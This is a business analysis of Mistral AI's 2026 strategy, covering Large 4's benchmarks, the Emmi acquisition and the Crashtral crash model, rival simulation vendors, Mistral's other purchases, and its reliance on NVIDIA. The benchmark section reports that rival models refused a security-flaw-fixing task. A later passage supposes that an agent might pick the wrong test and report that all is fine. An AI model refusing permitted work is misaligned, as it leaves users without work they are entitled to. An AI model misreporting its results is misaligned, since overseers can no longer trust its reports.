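Large 4 therefore trails the best American model by 39 points and the best Chinese open model by 20. It trails Kimi by a similar margin on the older index, where Kimi scored 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi only 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models, but that was before Fable 5.2, which leads Kimi by 18 or 19.

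Mistral's claim to the best Western open model may not have lasted long either. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights. EconoTimes reports that Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model less than six months old, on benchmarks.

Maier's review *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) calls Large 4 "mid-pack" and separates the independent results from Mistral's own. The independent coding result is good. Large 4 scores 48% on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, about level with GLM-5.3, and uses 47% fewer tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. Its best-known result is the top score on a test of finding and fixing security flaws, but this is partly because rivals such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused the task.

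Cost is another weakness. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the preview's biggest flaw. Artificial Analysis has since measured the released model at $2.06 per task, down from $4.21 for the preview. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, more than twice Large 4's score, at $1.27 per task. A manufacturer willing to use a hosted American model has little reason to choose Large 4 for general work.

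A client that wants to run the model itself has a harder choice. Kimi's 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, while Large 4 fills about half a terabyte. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 processors has 1.1 terabytes, so Large 4 fits on one and Kimi needs two. Stock told Nolan that manufacturers and other regulated customers ask above all for "business continuity", which both models offer once a client has downloaded them. Large 4 costs less to host and comes from a European supplier, but Kimi is much more capable.

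None of the index's nine tests involves predicting a crash, so the ranking doesn't measure Crashtral's performance. It is relevant to the agents that are meant to operate a client's engineering software. The closest test is Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line, much as an agent would when preparing files for a solver. Large 4 completes 41% of the tasks. Mistral raised that from 28% with three more weeks of training, which is fast progress, but Kimi completes 67%.

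Mistral could work around this by offering other companies' models, and it has already begun to do so. Artificial Analysis lists 11 models as available from Mistral, including GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai. A client could also pair Mistral's crash model with an agent from Moonshot or Anthropic. That would protect the physics business from the weakness of Mistral's language models, but it would undo Mensch's plan to sell one integrated platform.

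### The companies that own the solvers

Mistral faces different rivals in industrial simulation, and most of them have been in the field for decades. The largest have recently grown through acquisitions. Siemens completed its purchase of Altair, an American simulation company, in March 2025 for about $10 billion. Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, completed its purchase of Ansys that July for about $35 billion. Each paid more than 25 times the reported price of Emmi.

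Ansys owns LS-DYNA, one of the most widely used crash solvers, and Fluent, a standard tool for fluid flow. Engineers have compared these programs' results with physical tests for decades, so they know which settings to trust and can defend the results to a regulator. Ansys also sells SimAI, a service that trains surrogate models on a client's past simulations. A carmaker that already licenses LS-DYNA can try SimAI without finding a new supplier. Mistral has no solver of its own and no such existing relationship with the carmaker.

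Siemens has a similar range and also makes the controllers that run production lines. Its software covers design, simulation and managing the many versions of each part. Through Altair it gained HyperMesh, which many carmakers use to build their meshes, and PhysicsAI, a surrogate tool that works within the same software, so engineers can train a surrogate without exporting files. In January 2026 Siemens and NVIDIA expanded their partnership, with plans to run all of Siemens's simulation software on graphics processors and to add more AI physics models.

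Crashtral depends on the work of these two rivals. OpenRadioss, the solver that produced its training data, is the open-source version of Radioss, which Siemens now owns through Altair. The public vehicle models that Mistral simulated were built for LS-DYNA. Mistral was free to use both, and neither company can take the finished model away. But Mistral's best physics model so far imitates a competitor's solver, and that competitor can produce as much of the same data as it likes.

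Dassault Systèmes is the most awkward rival, because it is also French, also promises sovereignty and has been a partner of Mistral since 2024. It makes CATIA, which is used to design many aircraft and cars, and Abaqus, which simulates stress and impact. Airbus agreed in 2019 to use Dassault's platform across its design and production work, and BMW chose it in 2024 as the core of its future engineering system. Two of Mistral's best-known industrial clients therefore keep much of their engineering data in Dassault's software. In February 2026 Dassault announced its own partnership with NVIDIA to build AI models grounded in physics for industry, and if those models work well, it will need Mistral less.

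Mistral has an advantage over these companies because it has no solver income to protect. They earn much of their income from solver licences, and a surrogate that replaces half of a client's runs could reduce those sales, so they may price surrogates high or promote them as an extra. Mistral can also train on results from any solver, which suits a manufacturer that uses several, although SimAI accepts data from other solvers too.

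### NVIDIA and the physics AI specialists

NVIDIA gives away tools for building surrogates because it profits when engineers buy more processors. Its open-source package PhysicsNeMo includes ready-made network designs and training code. In November 2025 NVIDIA added Apollo, a family of open physics models, and named Siemens, Synopsys and PhysicsX among the companies that would use them. NVIDIA makes the chips and the software that runs on them, and has partnerships with nearly every solver vendor. It also worked with General Motors on the 2025 crash study mentioned earlier.

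This limits what Mistral can charge. A large carmaker can use the free code, its own archive and a few machine-learning engineers to build a surrogate it owns outright. Mistral has to improve on that alternative by enough to justify its fee. Mistral is also NVIDIA's partner, which may help it get early access to new tools but does not prevent other companies from using them.

PhysicsX, based in London, has the business most like Emmi's. Engineers from Formula One founded it in 2019, and it combines a software platform with specialists who work alongside the client. In June 2025 it raised $135 million, about eight times Emmi's seed round, from investors including Siemens. It had more than 150 staff at the time, compared with Emmi's 30-odd a year later. Its advantage over Mistral is several more years of projects, in which its engineers have learned how surrogates fail when clients use them.

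Neural Concept, a Swiss company, grew out of research at the technical university in Lausanne in 2018. It sells software that engineers use themselves to train surrogates and search for better designs, and it has named Airbus and Bosch among its users. It raised another $100 million in December 2025 in a round led by Goldman Sachs. Its product was in use before Emmi existed, which matters to buyers who want a reference from an existing customer before signing.

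Neither specialist has a language model comparable to Large 4 or data centres to rent out. Having both is an advantage for Mistral only if manufacturers want to buy everything from one supplier. A carmaker that already has a cloud provider and an office chatbot might prefer a company that only does simulation.

Several of Mistral's rivals are European, which also weakens the claim that Europe needs Mistral to avoid American control of its engineering software. Siemens is German, Dassault French, Neural Concept Swiss and PhysicsX British. Mistral is the only European company that combines physics models with a large language model of its own, but a manufacturer can buy European simulation tools from other companies.

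### Could general agents make physics models unnecessary?

Laboratories that do not sell physics models pose a different threat. An agent from OpenAI or Anthropic can already write scripts, run programs and read the results. If it can operate the crash solver LS-DYNA as well as an engineer can, a manufacturer might see no need for a specialised crash model. It would keep the solver it trusts and give the tedious work to a general agent that improves every few months.

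The leading models are getting good at work of this kind. Artificial Analysis uses Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which agents carry out 70 scientific research tasks on a computer and get credit for a task only if the result passes every check. In October, GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the tasks and Kimi 34%. In November, OpenAI's newer models took the lead. The tasks are not crash simulations, and a design team could not leave an agent unattended if it failed a third of the time. But a company planning for the next five years should not assume that agents will keep failing this often.

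Mistral's reply is that the agent still has to wait for the solver. Suppose an engineer spends two hours on each round of design, preparing the files and studying the results, and an agent does the same work in ten minutes. The solver takes ten hours and the surrogate three minutes, as in the earlier crash example. Each round then takes:

| Who runs the round | With the solver | With the surrogate |
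|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 12 hours | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Agent | 10 hours 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Replacing the engineer with an agent shortens a round by 15%, while replacing the solver with a surrogate shortens it by 83%. An agent with a surrogate finishes a round 47 times faster than an agent with the solver. In two weeks, an agent using the solver could complete 33 rounds, each building on what it learned from the last. An agent using a surrogate could complete about 1,300, even after spending the first 50 hours on 100 solver runs to tune the surrogate. Better agents therefore make a surrogate more valuable, because once the human delays are gone, the solver accounts for nearly all the time in a round.

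That reply has limits, because an agent can run 20 variants at once with the solver. Its 33 rounds would then cover 660 designs, which may be enough if it chooses them well. Solvers are also getting faster. Graphics processors have already shortened many airflow simulations, although crashes are harder to speed up because the pattern of contact keeps changing. If a crash run took one hour instead of ten, the surrogate's speed advantage per round would fall from 47 times to about five.

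Among the thousands of variants in a long search, the ones with the best predicted scores include some that are good and some that the surrogate has overrated. The more designs the agent tries, the more overrated ones reach the top of the list. So the solver has to check designs during the search, which uses up some of the time the surrogate saved.

A more serious version of the sceptics' argument is that the agent could build the surrogate itself. It could train and test a model within a few days, using a carmaker's archive, NVIDIA's free code and Emmi's published methods. The client would still get fast predictions, without needing Mistral to supply them. The speed comparison shows that surrogates are valuable, but it does not show that they will remain scarce.

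Mistral would still have pretrained models and its staff's expertise to sell. Pretrained models give clients a head start. Crashtral, for example, saved 64 simulations on an unfamiliar truck. With ten-hour simulations run 20 at a time, that saves about 30 hours, which is useful but hardly decisive for a client with a large archive. Clients would also need people who can tell a sound prediction from a merely plausible one, because an agent that trains a surrogate may choose the wrong test and report that everything is fine, as an engineer could have done with Emmi's wing model. For now this expertise is probably worth more than the model weights, but it is the slowest part of the business to grow because it depends on hiring.

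### What would show that specialisation works

A benchmark that Mistral designs and runs itself will not persuade a sceptic. A manufacturer could run a more convincing test with its own unreleased designs. It might give Mistral, Ansys, PhysicsX and an in-house team using NVIDIA's code the same 100 solver runs and the same two weeks, then ask each team to predict the withheld results for another 50 designs.

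An engineer would learn less from the average error than from how many of the ten best designs each model placed near the top, how large its worst error was at a critical point, and whether it gave any warning when it was wrong. The manufacturer should also count the hours that each supplier's engineers spent on the task. If Mistral won by a small margin with three times the staff, the result would reflect the work of its consultants more than the quality of its model.

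Such tests are expensive and firms seldom publish them, so contracts may be the best evidence outsiders have. A renewal is stronger evidence than a first contract, especially if the client pays for it from an engineering budget instead of an innovation fund. Mistral sells annual licences and signed several of its industrial agreements in May 2026, so the first informative renewals could come in mid-2027. Renewals by BMW or Airbus, particularly for physics models, would be the most informative, because both companies could buy a competing product from Dassault on the platform they already use.

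If those clients instead kept Mistral's language models for documents and fault logs but bought their surrogates from a solver vendor, the sceptics would have been right about Emmi, even if Mistral as a whole continued to grow.

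## Do Mistral's acquisitions form one strategy?

Emmi's products could disappoint while the rest of Mistral prospers, but only if the two have little to do with each other. The three readings of the deal differ on how closely they are connected. People who see a sound specialisation expect physics models to make Mistral's other products more useful to manufacturers. Supporters of the sovereignty case want one European supplier to cover as many layers as possible. Sceptics expect the acquisitions to be unrelated purchases by a company looking for something to sell.

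Together, the five companies Mistral bought in 2026 fit a plan to sell large organisations everything they need to use AI. But that plan covers banks and law firms as much as factories, and of the five, only Emmi works mainly for industry.

### Five purchases in nine months

Mistral announced its first purchase, the Paris start-up Koyeb, on 17 February. Koyeb runs a "serverless" cloud platform, which finds a machine for a developer's program, starts more copies when demand rises and shuts them down when it falls. It also offers sandboxes, isolated spaces where code written by an AI agent can run without damaging anything else. Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* reports that 13 people, including the three founders, were to join Mistral's engineering team in March. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, said they would help build "a true AI Cloud". SiliconANGLE's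 *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the price and that Koyeb had raised $7 million in 2023.

Six months later, in August, Mistral released services close to Koyeb's speciality. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* describes a choice between running requests in Europe or the United States, and guaranteed service levels for critical work. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this Koyeb's engineers built. Mistral also wrote that most of its customers still run its models in their own data centres and cloud accounts, so Koyeb's work on installing models at a client's site may matter more than Mistral's own cloud.

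Mistral then bought Emmi, which had 30-odd staff, in May for a reported price close to €300 million. *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026* (Kitson, 2026) estimates the price at €330 million. Crashtral, previewed in December, is the clearest product so far from any of the five purchases.

The third company, Pimento, makes software that turns a brief, a brand's style and past campaign results into advertising images and short animations. Florent Facq and Tomás Yany founded it in Paris in 2022, and it began as a tool for collecting visual ideas. Mistral confirmed the purchase on 21 September and put the price at "several million euros". Dina (2026), in *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*, found more precise figures in the press, €3.8 million and €12.7 million.

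The two figures may describe the same deal, since the lower one is close to the cash part alone. According to Kitson, Mistral paid €3.6 million in cash for 48% of Pimento and issued 244,786 new shares, worth about €9.1 million, for the other 52%, for a total of €12.7 million. The cash payment values the whole company at €7.5 million, while the share payment values it at €17.5 million. Part of that gap could reflect the rise in Mistral's own valuation that month. But if the people who took shares were mainly founders and staff, Mistral paid more to those it wanted to keep. That would fit the account of a person familiar with the deal, who told the French site L'Informé that Mistral cared more about Pimento's developers than its customers. The team went to work on Vibe, Mistral's assistant.

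New Material, a design studio, announced in October that it was joining Mistral. It designs and builds the software that companies need to use a language model in their work. For example, a legal department that summarises contracts with a model also needs to know where the documents are, who may read them and which clause supports an answer. FrenchWeb's *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026) reports that the studio claims six years of experience in fields including cars, retail, law and health. Its staff became a new unit called Solutions Design, which builds tools with clients and tells Mistral's product teams what those clients need. Neither the price nor the number of staff is public.

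The fifth and latest known purchase is SkipLabs, a French start-up founded by Julien Verlaguet, a former Meta engineer. Its six engineers formed a team called Language, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026). They are to develop ways to check code written by AI agents. Agents need precise error messages, whereas a human programmer can work out a vague one, and they need them quickly because they check their work so often.

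SkipLabs specialises in software that, after a change, recalculates only what the change affects. Suppose a full check of a program with 10,000 files takes a minute, and an agent makes 200 edits that each affect 50 files. Checking every file after each edit would take more than three hours in total, while checking only the affected files would take about a minute. SkipLabs raised $8 million in 2025. Mistral has not disclosed the purchase price or a date for a product.

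| Company | Announced | Price | Staff | Place inside Mistral | Released since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | February | Not public | 13 | Engineering | Related cloud services in August; Koyeb's part unclear |
| Emmi | May | €300–330 million, reported | 30+ | Science and Applied AI | Crashtral, as a preview |
| Pimento | September | €3.8 or €12.7 million, reported | Not public | Vibe | Nothing credited to the team |
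| New Material | October | Not public | Not public | Solutions Design (new) | No client project published |
| SkipLabs | November | Not public | 6 | Language (new) | No product or date |

Emmi probably cost far more than the other four companies together. Even if the three without a known price had cost €20 million each, a high estimate for teams of their size, Emmi would account for about 80% of the total. Mistral has therefore made one large bet on a technology and four small purchases that look intended mainly to hire people.

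### The plan Mistral published

In May, before it bought the last three companies, Mistral described physics AI as one part of a wider platform for industrial engineering. The other parts were language and multimodal models, tools for training custom models and for managing workflows, an agent for office work and coding, private computing infrastructure, and expert services. At its summit a day later, Mistral described its mission as "full-stack AI solutions for enterprises and governments".

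All five purchases fit that list. Koyeb belongs with the infrastructure, Emmi with the physics models and New Material with the expert services. Pimento and SkipLabs belong with the agent, since Pimento makes it easier to use and SkipLabs makes its code more reliable. Mistral wrote the list before the last three deals, so it did not invent the plan to justify them. But almost any small AI company would fit somewhere on such a broad list, so the match is only modest evidence of a plan.

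Mistral's own products are better evidence, because they show which of these areas it was already investing in. It launched Forge, its product for training custom models, at an NVIDIA conference. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, Mistral charges Forge clients for licences, help preparing data, and AI scientists who work inside the client's company. In one case it helped a hedge fund write tests for a private programming language, then trained a model to do well on them. Emmi's engineers work with clients in much the same way.

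eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* says, though, that analysts expect limited adoption of Forge at first, since training a model takes far more money and skill than connecting to an existing one. Mistral AI's sales page, *Custom model training*, reports more than 100 custom models in production but does not break the figure down by industry.

Vibe is the product that most of a client's staff would see. Mistral relaunched the assistant in May as a single agent that searches a user's inbox and calendar, drafts documents and carries a coding job from request to finished change. By December, Mistral AI's *Mistral Vibe (formerly Le Chat)* was promoting it first as a coding agent. That focus fits the purchase of SkipLabs well but the purchase of Pimento less well. Vibe also has a weak market position. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise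 et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) reports that it is far less well known than ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's Claude models are more popular even at Station F, the start-up campus in Paris.

### Robots and particle collisions

Two research projects look like extensions of the Emmi deal, but only one has a clear connection to it.

The first is Robostral Navigate, a robot-steering model that Mistral introduced on 8 July. It takes an instruction in ordinary language and the image from a single camera, then picks the point in the image where the robot should go next. If the destination is out of view, it gives a distance and a turn instead. Most competing systems use depth sensors or several cameras. In a standard simulated test, the model reached its goal in 76.6% of attempts in buildings that were not in its training data, 4.5 percentage points better than the best system with extra sensors.

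Reuters' *Mistral launches first robotics model in physical AI push* (2026) mentions the Robostral launch and the Emmi purchase together, and both serve factories. But Robostral's technology did not come from Emmi. Mistral says in *Robostral Navigate* that it started with its own model for locating objects in images and trained it on about 400,000 simulated routes through 6,000 scenes. That method does not use a model of airflow, heat or bending metal. Robostral also launched only seven weeks after the Emmi announcement, which left Emmi's staff little time to contribute much. Robostral is evidence that Mistral wants to sell to factories, but not that Emmi has changed what Mistral can build for them.

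Emmi's co-founder, Johannes Brandstetter, is central to the second project. On 15 October CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, signed a statement of intent with Mistral to develop a single "Large Physics Model" for particle collisions. Brandstetter, who did his doctorate at CERN, spoke for Mistral. The partners plan to train the model on billions of simulated collisions, much as Emmi trains its models on solver results.

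Most of the model's work would be to infer which particles caused the signals in a detector, the reverse of what a surrogate does. That job now takes a chain of specialised programs. CERN also hopes to use the model to evaluate future detector designs, which is closer to engineering. The partnership could help Mistral recruit physicists and learn to train models on very large sets of simulations. But it is a statement of intent rather than a contract for a product, and manufacturers don't need to reconstruct particle collisions.

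### All the pieces in one factory

The parts of Mistral's business could work together to help a maker of industrial pumps, for example. Suppose several customers report cracks in the impeller, the spinning wheel that pushes the water, and the company wants a stronger one that moves just as much water.

| Task | Mistral's part | Who built it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what the tool should do and who may open which files | Solutions Design | New Material | Team in place, no published project |
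| Learn the company's fault reports and part names | Forge | Mistral | On sale |
| Find similar failures and draft a brief for the redesign | Vibe | Mistral, now with Pimento's staff | On sale |
| Write a program that varies the impeller's shape | Vibe's coding mode | Mistral | On sale |
| Check the program before it runs | Code checks | SkipLabs | Announced, without a date |
| Run the program safely | Mistral's computing services or the client's machines | Mistral and Koyeb | On sale; Koyeb's part unclear |
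| Predict flow and stress in each variant | A physics model for pumps | Emmi | Custom project only |
| Use the predictions to choose the next variant | An agent for engineering software | Mistral and Emmi | In development |
| Move the new part through the factory | Robostral Navigate | Mistral | Steers a robot, but cannot pick up the part |

As far as outsiders can tell, none of the parts of the combined service that Mistral already sells depends on a company it bought. Mistral had a computing service before it bought Koyeb, an assistant before Pimento and custom training before Emmi. The acquired teams mostly work on the missing parts. That is a sensible reason to buy them, but it means Mistral has yet to deliver most of the combined service.

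Having one company own all of it has some practical advantages. If the agent proposes an impeller that fails, the pump maker has one supplier to call, and that supplier cannot blame the agent's mistake on another company's physics model. Emmi's researchers can also see how Mistral's agents misread a prediction, and change the physics model so that it outputs its uncertainty in a form the agents can use.

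However, parts with different owners can also exchange data. AI developers already share a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that lets one company's agent use another company's tool. Koyeb's platform can host such tools. If Mistral made Crashtral available through MCP, Claude or GPT could use it as easily as Vibe could, and a carmaker could choose the best agent and the best physics model separately. In August, Mistral added another developer's language model to its platform to give clients more choice. To justify owning every layer, Mistral has to make the layers work together noticeably better than a client could with a standard connection.

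### Reasons to doubt a single strategy

Pimento is the hardest purchase to explain as industrial strategy. Kitson sees it as Mistral's entry into online marketing, which has nothing to do with engineering. The better explanation is that Mistral wanted people who could improve Vibe, which engineers would also use. But by that standard, buying any good software team would count as industrial strategy.

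The timing supports a simpler explanation, that Mistral bought these companies because it could afford them. It announced its €3 billion funding round on 8 September and bought Pimento, New Material and SkipLabs within the next two months. A company with new money and highly valued shares can buy small teams that it might otherwise have tried to recruit one person at a time. Such purchases can be good value even if they aren't part of a larger strategy.

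FrenchWeb's warning that more layers bring more costs, competitors and dependencies applies to each of these moves. Koyeb's engineers work in a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. A Vibe customer can switch to ChatGPT or Claude. New Material competes for work with large consultancies, including some, such as Capgemini, that help sell Mistral's models. If Mistral takes too many of those projects, its partners will have less reason to recommend it. Managers' attention may be the scarcest resource at a company of about a thousand people. An urgent problem with a bank's assistant could easily take engineers away from a physics project that will not earn much for two years.

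Mistral's other work is also hard to fit into a single strategy. The Next Web mentions an alliance with the German defence company Helsing and talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model. It regards these as part of the same strategy as the industrial launch because they all serve European customers who care about sovereignty. That describes Mistral's customers fairly, but a tool for finding security flaws does not necessarily improve a crash model just because both are sold to similar customers.

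### OpenAI and Anthropic do much the same

FrenchWeb points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are also investing in turning models into working tools. Both have copied Palantir's practice of placing engineers with clients. In May 2026, the month of the Emmi deal, both backed new companies to do this work on a larger scale. OpenAI set up the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from the private-equity firm TPG and other investors, and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers. Anthropic formed a services company, largely for mid-sized businesses, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs.

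Mistral's smaller purchases have American counterparts too. Anthropic bought Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025, and OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Both wanted to improve their coding agents, which is also why Mistral bought SkipLabs. In infrastructure, Techzine compares the Koyeb deal with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* notes that Amazon launched a similar service, Nova Forge, three months before Mistral launched Forge.

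So little about buying the layers around a model is distinctively European. AI developers everywhere have found that companies struggle to get value from a model alone, and that the supplier who solves this problem is hard to replace. Mistral's plan is more credible because better-funded rivals have reached the same conclusion, but Mistral cannot expect the plan alone to set it apart from them. It is also badly outspent in deployment services, since OpenAI's new company started with more money than Mistral raised in its September round.

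Emmi is the main exception, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made a comparable purchase in engineering simulation. The Next Web named only one close American equivalent to Mistral's industrial launch, Google's partnership with the Japanese robot maker Fanuc. Mistral also stands out for its willingness to install models on a client's own machines. Both differences matter more to a company like Airbus than to a retailer, so industry is the distinctive part of Mistral's strategy, even though most of its purchases were not industrial.

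### Evidence that would settle the question

The most convincing product would be one an engineer could use without knowing which team built each part. For example, an engineer might ask Vibe to make a door panel lighter, and Vibe would write the program, check it, run it in a sandbox and return a physics model's predictions. That would draw on SkipLabs, Koyeb and Emmi. Mistral could build a demonstration quickly, so the test is whether a client uses the product in daily work.

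Clients' purchases would be just as informative. Airbus has licensed Mistral's full range, but the licence does not show which products Airbus engineers use. ASML is already close to being a client for several layers, but as a major shareholder it might buy more from Mistral than an independent company would.

A better measure would be how often clients who buy physics models also buy other Mistral products. If eight out of ten physics clients also rented computing from Mistral, compared with two out of ten other clients, that would suggest that Emmi helps to sell those products. The comparison would need to be between companies of similar size, because large companies tend to buy more of everything. If most physics clients bought only physics models, Emmi would in effect be a separate business owned by Mistral.

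Mistral has not published figures like these, but it may eventually have to publish some of them. According to 24matins, Mensch told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he wants to list the company on the stock market, not sell it. Investors would then expect accounts showing what its largest acquisitions cost, how revenue divides between its main lines of business, and whether it has written down the value of anything it bought.

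## How much foreign dependence remains?

Mistral's purchases let a European client buy more layers of the stack from one European company. This reduces the client's dependence on American suppliers only as far as Mistral itself can do without them. Supporters of the sovereignty case say Mistral controls the layers that matter most, while sceptics point to the American chips those layers run on.

The earlier questions about ownership, law, weights, data centres, chips and cut-offs give these answers for Mistral in December 2026:

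| Layer | Who controls it | Did Emmi change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA, an American company whose chips TSMC makes in Taiwan | No |
| Chip software | NVIDIA, through its CUDA platform | Yes, because engineering work will use more of it |
| Data centres | Mistral runs the machines, while partners provide sites and power | No |
| Models | Mistral, and any client that holds the weights | Yes, it added physics models |
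| Engineering applications | Mistral for its agents; Siemens, Dassault and Synopsys for many design tools and solvers | Slightly |
| Deployment staff | Mistral | Yes, it added more than 30 specialists |
| Capital | Founders, and investors from Europe, the United States and Asia | Barely; the sellers reportedly took some shares |
| Customers | Mostly European, plus Microsoft as a very large buyer of computing | It gave manufacturers another reason to buy |

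### NVIDIA's chips in Mistral's data centres

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, in a data centre built by the French company Eclairion. Reports of how many NVIDIA processors it holds differ by more than 4,000.

Sources give two GPU counts for Mistral's computing cluster in France, an older figure of 18,000 and a newer one of 13,800. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) describes a 40-megawatt cluster to be delivered in phases, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *Fluidstack Delivers Europe’s Largest AI Supercomputer To Mistral AI In 2025* gives 18,000 as the size it could grow to. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million to install and run 13,800 NVIDIA GB300 processors, which would bring the site to 44 megawatts, according to Linklaters, the lenders' law firm. Around June, NVIDIA wrote that Mistral's first deployment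 was already running with "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems".

The figures of 13,800 and 18,000 processors cannot be separate purchases, because the site lacks the power for 31,800. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of these processors in what its vice president of science called a 10-megawatt cluster, so each needs about 2.6 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, the site's 44 megawatts would support about 17,000. Most likely, 18,000 is the planned total, the loan paid for 13,800, and an earlier batch makes up the rest. Mistral has not confirmed this. Laurent (2026) notes in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* that the company did not say what share of the 44 megawatts the new chips would use.

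Mistral wants 200 megawatts of data centre capacity in Europe by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes a €4 billion programme in France and Sweden, including a 10-megawatt site for running models at Les Ulis, near Paris. Mistral has also reserved 96 megawatts at Fouju, south-east of Paris, but that site should open in early 2028, after the 2027 deadline, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Linklaters says the goal is to "secure" 200 megawatts, so Mistral could meet it with signed contracts before many of the machines are in place.

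A gigawatt would power about 380,000 processors at today's power consumption, or fewer future ones, which will each use more. Unless Mistral finds another supplier, its dependence on NVIDIA will grow more than 20-fold by 2030. The French computer maker Bull and Taiwan's Foxconn plan to build NVIDIA's next servers in France and the Czech Republic, but assembling them in Europe would make little difference because the processors will still be NVIDIA's.

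### NVIDIA's engineering software

Mistral's engineering work is also becoming more dependent on NVIDIA's software. On 21 October 2026 Mistral announced a collaboration that combines Large 4 and its own physics models with NVIDIA's CUDA-X, Warp and Omniverse. CUDA-X is a collection of libraries for heavy calculations, built on CUDA, the platform that lets programmers use NVIDIA's processors for work other than graphics. Warp lets engineers write simulation code in Python and run it on those processors at high speed. Omniverse provides libraries for building three-dimensional scenes, and Mistral's models are to help produce objects for them that have physical properties as well as a shape.

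The companies also plan public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models. Their separate tests for agents will measure running time and computing cost as well as correctness. Buyers need such tests, but time and cost depend on the hardware. If the reference runs use NVIDIA's processors and libraries, a model written for another company's chips could look slow even if its predictions are just as accurate. Reporting accuracy separately from speed would reduce that problem.

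Physics models need few chips, so a shortage would hurt Mistral's language models first. Dependence on NVIDIA's software is more serious. Mistral produced Crashtral's training data with an open-source solver on ordinary processors, which both Intel and AMD sell. If it moves that work to simulation code written with Warp and CUDA-X, it will get results sooner but will need NVIDIA's chips for a job that almost any server can do today. Mistral could limit the risk by keeping the open-source solver working.

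### Moving to other chips

Mistral could copy Crashtral's weights to another company's processor unchanged, but the code that uses them is harder to move. Developers usually write such networks in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that also runs on AMD's graphics processors, but Mistral would have to rewrite any routines its engineers had tuned for NVIDIA. Warp code runs only on ordinary processors or NVIDIA's graphics processors, so Mistral would have to rewrite it to use AMD's.

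Mistral would then have to show that the new version makes the same predictions. Different chips add and round numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly. These differences should rarely matter in a model whose typical error is several millimetres, but a carmaker would want to compare predictions for a few hundred crashes on both machines before trusting the change. A small team could probably move Crashtral within months. Moving the training of a model like Large 4 would be a much larger project, because that training runs across thousands of linked processors.

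AMD would give Mistral a second supplier and a better negotiating position on price. But AMD is also American, so the same export rules would apply to its chips. Huawei's processors are outside American control, but buying them would make Mistral dependent on China instead. Several young European companies are designing AI chips, though none sells one that could replace NVIDIA's for training large models.

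Mensch told CNBC in May that Mistral should eventually have its own chips and that they could reduce its costs, according to Digital Today. NDTV quotes him more cautiously, as saying only that the company "is not ruling it out". A chip designed by Mistral would end its dependence on NVIDIA's designs, but a foreign factory would almost certainly have to make it. Samsung, which led Mistral's latest funding round, owns one of the few factories capable of doing so, but the companies have announced no plan for Samsung to make Mistral's chips.

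### Shareholders, lenders and votes

Mistral's capital is more mixed than its chip supply. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, which became the main shareholder with an 11% stake and received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee (Invezz, 2025). Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists NVIDIA and the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed among the existing investors that took part.

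Mistral's $830 million loan of March 2026 came mostly from French lenders: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, La Banque Postale and Natixis. Britain's HSBC and Japan's MUFG provided the rest. No American bank took part, although the money was for American hardware. The loan was limited-recourse, meaning the banks expect repayment mainly from the data centre's income and have only a restricted claim on Mistral's other assets. If the data centre earns too little, the lenders could lose money without being able to take over Mistral's models.

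In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion. Samsung led the round with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an American firm that already held shares. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) names the American firm Advent, Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock as new shareholders. ASML, NVIDIA and several American venture firms invested again.

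FrenchWeb calculates that investors in the €3 billion round received less than 14.3% of Mistral's shares, at a valuation of over €21 billion. The company's valuation rose by about 80% in a year, but the value of existing shares rose by only about 54%, because part of the increase was the new cash. The calculation assumes that Mistral issued new shares for the whole €3 billion. FrenchWeb notes that the company has not said whether some investors sold old ones.

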